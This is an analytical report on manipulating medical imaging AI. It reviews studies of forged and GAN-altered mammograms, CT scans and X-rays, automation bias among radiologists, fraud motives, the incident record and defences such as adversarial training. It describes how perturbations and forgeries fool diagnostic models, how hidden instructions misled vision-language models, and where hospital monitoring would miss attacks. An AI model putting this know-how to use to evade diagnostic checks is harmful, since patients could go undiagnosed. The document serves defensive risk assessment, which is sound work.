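Zhou and colleagues used GANs to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and remove it from mammograms of patients with cancer. They tested the altered images on a diagnostic model they had trained themselves. Of the 363 images the model had originally classified correctly, 251 (69.1%) fooled it after alteration. Removing cancer fooled the model in 42 of 44 images, and inserting it did so in 209 of 319. But the model had missed 30 of 74 cancer images before any alteration, so these rates may not apply to a good commercial product.

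Five breast imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 mammograms was real or fake. Half were fake. Next, they studied 100 real images, each beside its altered version, and judged another 440 images. The table gives the share of each type they recognised correctly.

| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes, before training | Fakes, after training | Real images, before training | Real images, after training |
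|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Before training, the five readers recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes. These figures mean little without the results for real images, because a reader who called everything fake would catch every forgery. Reader 2 caught more fakes after training but then accepted only about half of the real images. After training, Reader 5 classified 46% of all the images correctly, which is worse than guessing. Only Reader 3 improved substantially at detecting fakes with little loss of accuracy on real images.

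The readers also doubted real images when there were no fakes. Earlier in the experiment, they had judged 100 mammograms without knowing that all were real, and three of the five readers each did not accept between 40% and 47% of them as real. The images may have looked odd because the researchers had shrunk them to about half their original width and height or less. The readers may also have doubted them because people asked to look for fakes tend to find them.

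It is hard to guess how full-size images would change the results. When two of the readers repeated the test at an even lower resolution, Reader 1 caught more of the fakes (61%, up from 29%) and Reader 2 caught fewer (31%, down from 51%).

Zhou and colleagues tested whether radiologists can spot a forgery when that is their only task. Mirsky and colleagues gave radiologists CT scans without warning them about forgeries, to see whether a forgery would change what they concluded about a patient. The CT result is therefore more direct evidence of a threat to patients, even though it comes from fewer readers.

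### X-rays generated entirely by AI

*The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues, *Radiology*, March 2026) tested 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them fake. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, produced 77 fakes of various parts of the body. RoentGen, a research model from Stanford, produced 55 fake chest X-rays.

The study's best-known figure, 41%, is the share of radiologists (seven of 17) who realised that there were AI-generated images in the set before anyone told them. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, makes clear that the figure counts radiologists, but news reports differ on it. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, wrote in *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* that "only 41 per cent spontaneously identified AI-generated images", which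 is easy to misread. AI or Not, a company that promotes its own detection software, wrongly claimed in a press release that radiologists had identified 41% of the fake X-rays.

At that stage, the radiologists were diagnosing the ChatGPT fakes and an equal number of real X-rays, and rating their technical quality. According to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, an article from RSNA, which publishes the journal, the researchers then asked the radiologists whether they had noticed anything unusual. The 41% doesn't show how many fakes the seven radiologists could have picked out. It also comes from a set in which half the images were fake, and a radiologist who saw a single fake in a normal week would be much less likely to notice a pattern.

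Once they knew about the fakes, the radiologists correctly sorted 75% of the ChatGPT set and 70% of the RoentGen set. Guessing would give 50%. Individual scores on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58% to 92% and did not correlate with years of experience. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five fakes escaped detection. If this refers to the ChatGPT set, 75% overall accuracy means the radiologists also mistook about three in ten real X-rays for fakes.

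Four general-purpose AI models did the same sorting task and scored between 57% and 85% on the ChatGPT set. GPT-4o scored highest, but it had generated the fake X-rays in that set, and its accuracy fell to 75.5% on the RoentGen set. The models only classified X-rays as real or fake, so their scores don't measure how often a forgery would make a radiology product give a wrong diagnosis.

Many of the fakes looked too perfect, with overly smooth bones, symmetrical lungs and unusually clean fractures. Tordjman and colleagues collected their data between April and August 2025, and newer image generators may no longer produce these flaws.

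### Using a real X-ray as the starting point

In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer image generators from OpenAI and Google. Each generator made two versions of 320 X-rays showing an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or pneumonia. It made one version from a written description alone and the other from the description and a normal X-ray of a person of the same sex and similar age.

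Four radiologists recognised 56.1% of the fake X-rays generated from text alone but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray. They wrongly called 7.6% of real X-rays fake. A real X-ray already contains believable ribs, grain and shading, so the generator has less to produce. Fakes showing a collapsed lung were the easiest to recognise, perhaps because the thin line at the edge of the lung is hard to generate.

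These results are limited evidence of how well a radiologist's suspicion would work as a safeguard in a hospital, where forgeries would be rare. If 100 out of 100,000 X-rays were forgeries of the harder kind, radiologists would flag 34 of them at the rates in this experiment, along with about 7,600 real X-rays. Only about one in 224 flagged X-rays would be a forgery. The rates in a hospital would differ, because 80% of the X-rays in the experiment were fake, which may have made the readers more suspicious than usual. Less suspicious readers would raise fewer false alarms, but they would probably also catch fewer forgeries.

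Radiologists did much better when they could compare a fake X-ray with a real one. When a radiologist missed a fake based on a normal X-ray, Wang and colleagues showed it beside a real X-ray of the same disease and asked which one was fake. The radiologists chose correctly in 79% of cases for OpenAI's generator and 84% for Google's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But they knew that one of the two was fake, and the real X-ray generally showed a different person. In ordinary work, a radiologist compares a patient's new scan with that patient's own earlier ones, without being told that any of them is fake.

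### What a forged scan has to match

An X-ray generated from text doesn't depict a particular person, so if an attacker puts it in a patient's file, the shape of the ribs and heart may not match earlier scans, and an old fracture or a pacemaker may be missing. Zhou and colleagues expect radiologists to catch such a replacement because they have the patient's history and previous images. The danger to a patient with a long imaging record is therefore probably lower than the findings of Tordjman and colleagues suggest. Those findings are more relevant when someone, such as an insurer or a court, sees an image without that record.

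A targeted change to a patient's own scan passes the anatomy check, but it still has to fit the rest of the evidence:

- **Earlier scans.** A tumour that was there last year and has vanished without treatment should raise questions. A new tumour may not, because cancers do appear between scans. Earlier scans therefore protect best against the removal of a known disease, provided that the attacker hasn't altered them too.
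- **Other views.** A mammogram examination usually includes two views of each breast, so a tumour should normally appear in both. Zhou and colleagues showed their readers one image at a time, which removed this check. The CT forgeries were three-dimensional and so were consistent from slice to slice.
- **Symptoms and other tests.** A patient with a large collapsed lung is likely to be short of breath. Someone who comes for cancer screening may have no symptoms at all, so a forged result contradicts nothing.
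- **The next scan.** A doctor who suspects lung cancer usually orders more tests, and a fresh scan would show that an added tumour isn't there, unless the attacker alters that scan as well. A removed tumour may lead to no further tests for months.

Removing disease is therefore the more dangerous attack when the disease is new and the patient feels well. Radiologists who had been warned of tampering also found removals harder to detect than insertions in CT scans, though radiologists in the mammogram study recognised inserted and removed cancers at fairly similar rates.

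Mirsky and colleagues argue that context offers less protection than it seems to. Doctors sometimes treat patients based on a scan alone, and some real injuries and cancers don't show up on other tests. They add that an attacker who only wants to frighten someone, such as a political candidate, may succeed even if no treatment follows. These objections are reasonable, but a scare that ends with a clean follow-up scan does much less damage than an unnecessary operation. None of the reader studies measured how often doctors would go on to operate.

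### What a realistic test would include

All four experiments used far more forgeries than any hospital is likely to see, and in three, the readers' main or only task was to look for them.

| Study | Type of forgery | Readers' task | Share of forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirsky and colleagues | Small area of a CT scan | Diagnosis, then spotting forgeries | 75%, then 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Cancerous tissue in a mammogram | Spotting forgeries | 50% in the mixed sets |
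| Tordjman and colleagues | Whole X-ray | Diagnosis and image quality, then spotting forgeries | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | Whole X-ray, with or without a real one as a basis | Spotting forgeries | 80% |

The context missing from these tests matters more than the share of forged scans. Mirsky and colleagues do not mention giving the radiologists medical histories or earlier scans. Wang and colleagues gave the readers each patient's age, sex and main finding, but the finding described what the image was supposed to show, so it could not help them detect a fake.

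A better test would put forged scans into copies of real patient files, with earlier scans, all the usual views, the referring doctor's note and test results. Radiologists would read them at full resolution in their normal viewing software and write ordinary reports. They would have agreed beforehand to join a study without being told its purpose. The researchers would use old cases, so that no patient's care depended on the answers, and would include scans with disease added and scans with disease removed. They would also let radiologists request another scan and show them what it would have revealed.

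A study in which forgeries are rare requires a lot of radiologists' time. If one CT scan in 100 were forged, a radiologist would have to read 6,000 scans to see 60 forgeries, which would take 1,000 hours at ten minutes per scan. Researchers could spread the work over many hospitals, with each radiologist seeing only one or two forgeries over several weeks.

The test should also compare radiologists working alone with radiologists who see the AI's result. If a forgery also deceives the AI, the AI's result might make a doubtful radiologist more confident, and none of these studies tested that. The most useful measurements would be how often a forgery changed the treatment a doctor recommended, and how often another scan or a colleague's opinion corrected the mistake in time.

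## How much care already depends on the AI's output

Radiologists can catch the AI's mistakes only on scans they look at. With most products, a radiologist looks at every scan, but a few products now file some reports without a radiologist's review, so the same altered image could be harmless in one hospital and dangerous in another.

### Ranking the uses

The table lists the main uses of the software, starting with the one where a wrong answer changes care the least.

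| Use | AI wrongly calls a scan normal | AI wrongly reports disease |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | The radiologist loses a chance to notice their own mistake | The radiologist looks again and may order an unnecessary test |
| Triage (reordering the reading list) | The scan waits longer | The scan jumps the queue and delays others |
| Drafted report | The radiologist starts from a text that leaves the disease out | The radiologist starts from a text that describes a disease the patient doesn't have |
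| Autonomous reading of normal scans | Nobody looks at the scan | A radiologist reads the scan as usual |

The order assumes that a delay does less harm than a missed diagnosis, which is not always true. An hour's delay for a patient with a large collapsed lung can do more harm than missing a harmless old scar.

Triage AI may also speed up reports on less urgent problems, such as fractures. SimonMed (2026), a US chain of imaging centres, tracked more than 510,000 X-rays of bones and joints from before it introduced triage AI in 2022 until 2025. The average time to report a fracture fell from about two days to under eight hours. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company may explain part of the improvement. An attacker who made the AI overlook a fracture could delay the report by roughly a day and a half. The patient might still wait no longer than before the AI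 arrived, since reports on X-rays without fractures also got faster.

An AI second opinion also matters more when it replaces a person's. Breast screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara granted CE mark for AI breast imaging software* describes a 2025 approval that lets a Berlin company's product act as an independent second reader. If a clinic uses it instead of the second radiologist, a successful attack on the AI removes one of the two checks.

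### How widely hospitals use it

The usual measure of scale is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of AI-enabled devices. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) counted 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, including 1,094 in radiology. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) used a later version of the list and counted 1,614 up to June 2026, including 1,230 in radiology. Its count up to December 2025 was 1,433, three more than the earlier paper's, probably because the FDA adds some devices late.

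These totals make the number of products that diagnose disease look larger than it is. A new version of a product can get its own entry. When Alshahrani merged the repeats, 1,195 devices remained, 878 of them in radiology. About a quarter of the original entries (399) are for imaging systems such as CT and ultrasound machines, where AI typically reduces noise or helps position the patient. Only 86 entries have the product code for triage software. The list also doesn't record how many hospitals use a device, only that it may be sold.

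Companies and governments publish figures on use, but nobody seems to have checked them independently. Aidoc (2026), which sells triage software, says that nearly 2,000 hospitals use its products, which support the care of about 60 million patients a year. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* reports that half of England's NHS trusts (the organisations that run public hospitals) had AI for chest X-rays in June 2026, and that all of them are due to have it by 2029. The NHS takes more than 7 million chest X-rays a year, and most of them could pass through such software by then.

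The government describes the English tools as a "second pair of eyes", which puts them at the safer end of the ranking. Most AI in radiology still only supports the radiologist's decisions, according to Sectra (2026), a Swedish company that sells imaging systems and autonomous AI. A very large number of scans therefore already pass through AI, but a radiologist still reads nearly all of them.

### Reports drafted by AI

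Software that drafts reports is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts text about chest X-rays. The designation speeds up FDA review but doesn't allow Aidoc to sell the product, and it covers only four life-threatening findings.

Some patients' radiology reports already start as AI drafts. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study* describes a US practice where, under a research protocol, AI models draft reports and radiologists review, edit and sign each one. The company says radiologists' efficiency rose by 27% for CT scans and 31% for X-rays. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a smaller prospective study of 296 patients, in which AI drafts shortened interpretation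 time by 18.3% and improved report quality.

If efficiency here means scans per hour, a 31% gain cuts the time per X-ray by about 24%. Neither source shows whether the radiologists saved that time on typing or on looking at the image. The difference matters for security because spending less time on the image weakens the radiologist's check, while typing faster does not. The models in the US practice are vision-language models, the type that hidden instructions misled in the prompt injection experiments.

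### Reading without a radiologist

Autonomous reading began with photographs of the retina. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks them for damage caused by diabetes. Family doctors can use it without a specialist interpreting the result. The Verge's *First autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reports that IDx-DR had held a CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union, since 2013.

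Chest X-rays followed in March 2022, when the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink. ChestLink files reports only on X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* recommends that hospitals first run ChestLink on old X-rays, then let it draft reports under supervision, and only then let it report alone. Sectra agreed to buy Oxipit in March 2026 and sells ChestLink through its marketplace, but neither company says how many hospitals have reached the last stage.

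In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced that it had received the first European certificate for AI that reports screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. The certificate covers only organised screening and excludes women with symptoms. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the AI doesn't classify as clearly normal. A monitoring system tracks equipment and daily performance at each site, and if the measurements leave set limits, it switches the site back to having radiologists read every mammogram. Whether a programme may use the autonomous mode depends on national guidelines.

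The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, the study on which Vara largely bases its case, didn't test the AI on mammograms that no radiologist read. In the study of about 463,000 women in Germany, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, but they still read the mammograms and chose when to use the software. This makes PRAIM good evidence for AI as an assistant.

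Britain does not allow autonomous reporting. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, explain that the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign each report. They favour moving carefully towards changing this, because Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and some 330,000 X-rays have been waiting more than 30 days for a report, a delay that also puts patients at risk.

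ChestLink sometimes clears abnormal X-rays even when nobody is attacking it. In a Danish test with 1,529 X-rays, it cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones and 120 of the 429 normal ones. It was cautious, and saved the radiologists only about 9% of the reading. AuntMinnie reports on the test, and the results appear in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026).

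Across the 11 studies in the review, the software caught an average of 97.8% of abnormal X-rays. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use. That seems too confident, because only one large study, a Russian one led by Vasilev himself, took place under real working conditions. In that study, the AI cleared about 315,000 X-rays from preventive check-ups, of which 290 (about one in 1,100) were abnormal.

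The review reports that the AI in this study caught 99.9% of abnormal X-rays, but that figure is based on counting 45% of the people examined as abnormal. Elsewhere the review gives the abnormal share of chest X-rays as 1 to 20%. The calculation may have counted every X-ray that the AI passed to a radiologist as abnormal. If only 1% of the people had really been ill, the same 290 misses would mean that the AI caught about 95% of them.

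A low threshold for clearing scans makes disease harder to hide. If a product clears only scans scored below 2%, an attacker hiding a disease scored at 60% must shift the log-odds about ten times as far as with a 50% threshold. Attacks that cause false alarms also achieve little against such a product, because they only send the scan to a radiologist.

But a successful attack on an autonomous product would be hard to notice. Nash and colleagues note that hospitals normally find reporting errors by comparing readers, which they can't do if no human reads the scans. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans. If they read 5%, the sample has a 23% chance of including at least one of five altered scans. Monitoring the cancer detection rate would not help much either. At the rate in PRAIM, a site that screens 10,000 women would find about 67 cancers, give or take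 eight by chance, so five missed cancers would not stand out.

### When radiologists follow the software

Automation bias is the tendency to follow software even when it is wrong. Aidoc lists it among the known risks of AI-drafted reports. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it by asking 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and about 45%.

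An invented example shows what this could mean in an attack. Suppose that an attacker alters the scans of five patients with cancer so that the AI calls them normal, while the cancers remain visible. A radiologist working unaided finds 85% of cancers. Let $b$ be the share of those finds that the radiologist gives up after seeing the AI's "normal". The expected number of cancers found is

$$5 \times 0.85 \times (1-b)$$

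| Who reads the five scans | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists, independently and unaided | 4.9 |
| One radiologist, unaided | 4.25 |
| One radiologist who gives up a quarter of the finds | 3.2 |
| One radiologist who gives up half | 2.1 |
| One radiologist who gives up three quarters | 1.1 |
| Nobody (the AI files the scans as normal) | 0 |

Keeping one unaided radiologist saves about four of the five patients from a missed cancer. If that radiologist defers to the AI half the time, the advantage over autonomous reading shrinks to about two patients, and at three quarters to one. (The figure for two radiologists is optimistic, because both are likely to miss the same difficult cancers.)

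The mammography experiment gives a rough idea of which rows are realistic. The drop from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists corresponds to a $b$ of 0.75, and the drop among the very experienced to about 0.45. The true values are probably lower, because the experiment compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, which may have helped the radiologists, rather than with unaided reading. Also, a radiologist who chooses the wrong category does not necessarily miss a cancer. On the other hand, radiologists who have used a reliable product for years may trust it more than volunteers trust an unfamiliar one.

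A hospital can reduce this bias without new technology by having radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's result. This works well when the AI gives a second opinion, but it would defeat the purpose of an AI-drafted report, which saves time because the radiologist doesn't start from scratch. Reading first also helps only if the cancer is still visible in the image, so it offers little protection against a forged scan.

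## Who would gain, and whether it has happened

A motive for altering scans isn't enough to produce an attack, because criminals prefer whichever method costs them least (the economic premise of Apruzzese and colleagues). For most people who might want to deceive imaging AI, altering scans isn't yet that method, though it comes closest for those committing billing fraud.

### Why fraud might come first

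Finlayson and colleagues based their 2019 prediction on what American clinics already do. Many bill for a more expensive service than the one they provided, which is called upcoding, and some doctors exaggerate how long an anaesthetic lasted. Insurers use software to look for such claims, so clinics have practice in tailoring what they submit to a program. Some of this tailoring isn't fraud. For patients with obesity, the Endocrine Society advised doctors to list the conditions that make up metabolic syndrome instead of billing for the syndrome itself, because insurers would probably refuse to pay for it. The codes on such a claim are all true, though the doctor has chosen them to get it paid.

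Finlayson and colleagues predicted that fraud would escalate from there. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier labels the photograph malignant. Fraudsters would first send photographs of other patients' moles. Once the insurer started checking that each picture showed the right patient, the fraudsters would add an imperceptible perturbation to the right patient's picture, which the clinic itself takes and submits.

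Dentists have already taken the first of these steps. The trade magazine Dentistry Today reports that Pearl, a company whose software checks dental claims, found reused X-rays in insurers' files. One provider had used the same X-ray of a toothless mouth to get dentures approved for almost 40 patients, and another had submitted one patient's X-rays 18 times. The software caught these because the images were identical, but it wasn't designed to detect altered ones.

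In an experiment published in 1999, researchers altered dental X-rays by hand, adding decay, fractures and large fillings, and asked insurers to approve treatment. The insurers approved it every time. A complaint against a dentist in New Mexico alleged that he had sent an insurer an X-ray with added decay to justify payment for a crown. In 2021 a federal judge refused to block the revocation of his licence.

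Scott Charmoli, a Wisconsin dentist, drilled away parts of his patients' teeth, X-rayed the damage and sent the images to insurers as if he had taken them before treatment. He billed more than $4.2 million for crowns between 2016 and 2019, and a jury convicted him in 2022. The X-rays were unaltered images of real damage, so checking the files for tampering would have found nothing.

Sceptics reply that false billing pays very well without any attack on AI. In 2025 US prosecutors charged 324 people over schemes with more than $14.6 billion in intended losses, according to the Justice Department's *Four Individuals Charged in Northern District of Texas with Health Care Fraud* (2025). A year later they charged another 455 over more than $6.5 billion, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026).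 Insurance Business' *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* reports that in the 2025 cases, prosecutors accused two marketing executives of using AI to fake recordings of patients agreeing to receive products. The recordings supported about $703 million in claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

The reply is right about the present, but it doesn't refute the prediction that fraudsters will move to harder methods only as insurers close off the easy ones. The last step of that prediction is less convincing now, because forging a scan no longer takes a specialist. Forgery looks like the more probable next step, since a forged picture can deceive both the insurer's classifier and a human auditor, while an auditor who looks at a perturbed picture still sees a harmless mole. With a perturbation, however, the clinic can blame the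 software for the error, because the picture shows what was really there.

### Forged papers in South Korea

The closest confirmed crimes involve medical paperwork. In December 2025 a court in Busan sentenced a man in his twenties to two years in prison for using ChatGPT to forge medical certificates (The Asia Business Daily, *Created Medical Certificates with ChatGPT and Demanded Insurance Payouts*). Insurers had paid him 150 million won (about $100,000) in 11 payments.

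The Korea Times' *Sophisticated AI-powered insurance fraud tests detection systems* (2026) describes a woman who filed 39 claims over three years for conditions from broken fingers to cancer. She used AI to fabricate document formats, hospital seals and doctors' signatures, and collected 25 million won before an insurer compared her papers with hospital records. The article doesn't mention her submitting a scan, although doctors usually use scans to diagnose fractures and cancers. Claimants have no reason to forge a CT scan if they can get paid by submitting a blurry photograph of a certificate.

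*Three Espressos and No Sleep* (2026), from the legal blog Korean Law Demystified, describes another Korean case, in which the fraudsters manipulated patients' bodies. A court sentenced an insurance agent to three years in prison for coaching more than thirty clients to fake an irregular heartbeat and produce abnormal test results.

American insurers disagree about how soon the next step will come. Recently Heard's *AI-powered Healthcare Fraud Has Insurers On Their Toes* reports that UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital and insurance group, and the agency that runs Pennsylvania's Medicaid programme say they haven't seen many AI-generated fraud attempts. But Highmark, another insurer, is adding a tool that looks for anomalies in medical images.

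### Everyone else with a motive

The other possible attackers also have simpler methods than altering a scan. The last column of the table lists conditions under which altering a scan might become the better choice.

| Attacker | Simpler method | When altering a scan might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Litigant | Forging a document | The case turns on the image, and nobody asks the hospital for its copy |
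| Trial sponsor | Leaving out inconvenient patients | A regulator accepts a measurement made by software as the trial's result |
| Extortionist | Ransomware | Hospitals can restore locked files quickly and stop paying |
| Insider | Editing or deleting a report | The image itself would reveal the insider's mistake |
| State | Shutting down a network or leaking real records | The harm has to look like an ordinary medical error |
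| Someone targeting one patient | Editing the patient's written record | The doctor relies on the image and orders no further tests |

Mickael Tordjman, who led the study of AI-generated X-rays, warned in a statement quoted by The Straits Times that a fabricated fracture could support a fraudulent lawsuit. Courts have already had to deal with other AI fakes. National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* describes one of the first cases in which a US judge caught a deepfake submitted as genuine evidence, in this case a video. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Man accused of fraud arrested*, prosecutors allege that a fraud suspect fooled a court with AI-generated documents. A forged fracture would be meant to deceive the judge and the experts on both sides, so it would threaten the court even if no hospital used imaging AI.

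Trial sponsors have a stronger reason to attack the software itself. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that regulators were interested in letting algorithms measure whether a treatment works. If they allowed this, a company could perturb post-treatment scans so that the software measured an improvement. Healthcare IT News' *Diagnostic AI may be vulnerable to cyberattacks, UPMC study shows* reports that the researchers who altered mammograms also listed favourable trial results as a possible motive. A sponsor that holds the images has access and time that an outside intruder lacks, and a single approval can be worth a great deal. But it would have to alter many scans consistently and keep its staff quiet, and anyone who later measured the originals could expose the fraud.

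People might attack these systems for reasons other than greed. Finlayson and colleagues imagined researchers "adjusting" a borderline result for a product they believed would save lives, and a doctor typing chosen phrases into a record so that an insurer's software would approve painkillers for a patient who badly needed them. Such people might never consider ordinary fraud, so comparing its profits with those of an attack does little to predict what they would do.

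Extortionists have the least need for new attack methods. *Healthcare in Europe* attributes to ransomware an estimated 71% of the EU health-sector incidents that disrupted patient care. *The Record*, a cybersecurity news site, reported in 2026 that after an attack on pathology services in London, an NHS trust estimated that staff had entered 161,560 test reports into patients' records late. The criminals delayed diagnosis on that scale without altering any images. Even a gang demanding ransom for a corrupted image archive could alter one scan as proof and falsely claim to have altered the rest.

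An insider might want to change a scan that everyone else has finished with. For example, a radiologist who overlooked a tumour would have a reason to remove it from the old image before the patient's lawyers ask for a copy. The radiologist could take their time and wouldn't need to fool any AI, but could be caught if another archive or the patient had kept the original.

The argument from cost is weakest for states, which can spend months preparing and may care more about staying hidden than about saving money. But even if a state caused a politician to be misdiagnosed, the next scan could correct the mistake.

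### What the incident record contains

The press and the research literature seem to contain no confirmed case of anyone maliciously altering a scan to mislead an AI product, or using an AI-generated scan to commit fraud. Regulators' files are harder to interpret because they may record an attack as a malfunction.

Incident databases can also make the record look worse than it is. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news stories about harm from AI. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026) classifies Tordjman's experiment as an "AI Incident", although the radiologists it deceived were volunteers in a study. OECD's *South Korea Launches Task Force to Combat AI-Driven Insurance Fraud* (2026) attributes losses of up to 9 trillion won to forgery with AI. But The Asia Business Daily's *Last Year's Insurance Fraud Hit 9 Trillion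 Won* gives that figure as an estimate of all undetected insurance fraud, and The Korea Times notes that nobody keeps separate statistics on forgery with AI.

A third entry, OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Injury Used in Attempted Nail Salon Fraud in South Korea* (2026), describes a real attempted crime. A customer tried and failed to extort money from a nail salon with photographs and medical documents altered using ChatGPT. All three entries involve AI and medical evidence, but none is an attack on imaging AI, so counting entries would overstate the number of such attacks.

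Po-Hao Chen has said that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. He was talking about cyberattacks of every kind, including ransomware, so his statement means that nobody publishes a count for radiology, not that the count is zero.

### An uncorroborated claim about an NHS trust

One website, AI Security Wire, claims that an attack on medical imaging AI has taken place in England. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says that an NHS trust in the East of England confirmed in May 2026 that someone had perturbed between 340 and 400 chest X-rays over about six weeks so that the trust's AI would miss disease. The trust reportedly informed NHS England, the data protection regulator and the medical devices regulator.

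No official body or established news outlet seems to have confirmed any of this. The article has no named author, cites no source, and doesn't name the trust or the AI's maker. It also contradicts itself. It says that the perturbation produced confident "no disease" scores, but that the maker became suspicious because too many scores fell in the middle of the range. An attack that only partly worked might explain both, though the article doesn't suggest this. It also says in one place that radiologists reviewed all the X-rays the AI had flagged, and in another that they reviewed every X-ray. The difference matters because a review of only the flagged X-rays would leave out those in which the AI had been misled into missing disease.

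The story could still be true, since a hospital might well want to keep such an incident quiet during an investigation. But the claim is specific enough for the trust or a regulator to confirm, and until one of them does, it doesn't count as the first known case.

### What silence proves

How reassuring it is to have no confirmed cases depends on how many hospitals could have been attacked, for how long, and how likely anyone was to notice. Let $N$ be the number of hospital-years (ten hospitals using AI for three years make 30), $r$ the number of attacks per hospital-year, and $q$ the chance that someone notices and reports an attack. If attacks happen independently, the probability of hearing about none is

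$$P(\text{no reports}) = e^{-rqN}$$

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. With any higher rate, silence would be a surprise. Solving for $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{\ln 20}{qN} \approx \frac{3}{qN}$$

The table assumes 1,000 hospital-years without a report. That number is invented, and so are the chances of noticing an attack.

| Share of attacks that someone notices | Upper bound on attacks per hospital-year |
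|---|---|
| All | 0.3% |
| One in two | 0.6% |
| One in nine | 2.7% |
| One in twenty | 6% |
| One in a hundred | 30% |

If only one attack in twenty comes to light, having no known attacks gives an upper limit twenty times as high. At a rate of 6% per hospital-year, the 1,000 hospital-years would contain about 60 attacks. Hospitals would be expected to notice three of them, with a 5% chance of noticing none. These are upper limits, so the true rate could be zero in every row.

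Adding more hospitals lowers the upper bound on the attack rate but not on the number of attacks, which stays at $r \times N$, or about $3/q$. If one attack in twenty becomes known, an absence of known attacks is consistent with up to about 60 attacks, whether they are spread over a hundred hospitals or ten thousand.

Nobody knows the real value of $q$ for altered scans, but South Korea's figures for insurance fraud of all kinds show that low values are realistic. Insurers there detected a record 1.16 trillion won of fraud in 2025, and undetected fraud is estimated at around 9 trillion won. They therefore caught roughly one won in nine, although this ratio doesn't directly measure the share of fraudsters they caught.

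The value of $q$ also differs between attackers. An extortionist has to tell the hospital, so $q$ is fairly high and the lack of cases is good evidence that extortion with altered scans is rare, although some hospitals may pay and keep quiet. Repeat fraudsters also tend to get caught. An insurer with a 5% chance of spotting each forged claim (another invented figure) would have an 86% chance of catching someone who filed 39 of them. But an attacker who changes one patient's scan once, and makes the result look like an ordinary mistake by the AI, might go unnoticed 999 times in 1,000. For such attacks, 1,000 hospital-years with no reported case give an upper bound of three attacks per hospital per year, which is too high to be informative.

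## Can hospitals detect and block manipulated images?

A hospital can protect the AI model by training it to resist small changes to images, or by adding software that looks for signs of tampering. It can also protect the images themselves by making sure that nobody can change a scan without leaving evidence. Protecting the images is more promising because it doesn't depend on guessing what an attack will look like.

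### Training a model on altered scans

The standard way to harden a model is adversarial training, which adds altered scans with their correct labels to the training set. Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ that keep the model's average error $L$ small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even after the worst change an attacker could make within a set limit:

$$\min_w \ \text{average}\Big[\max_{|d_i| \le e} L\big(f_w(x+d),\, y\big)\Big]$$

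As before, $x$ is the scan, $y$ its correct label, $d$ the change and $e$ the most each pixel can change. The part in brackets is an attack, so the developer has to attack the model repeatedly during training, which takes a lot of computing power. The model learns to resist only the sizes and kinds of change it trained on, and it usually becomes less accurate on unaltered scans.

*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) tested adversarial training on models that detect cancer in lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. Without a defence, a very small perturbation cut their accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% for CT, 76.4% to 23.9% for mammograms and 92.4% to 7.7% for MRI. The paper then compared adversarial training with a detector, a second network that removes suspicious images before they reach the model. The table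 gives the models' accuracy when half the test images were altered.

| Defence | Lung CT | Mammograms | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
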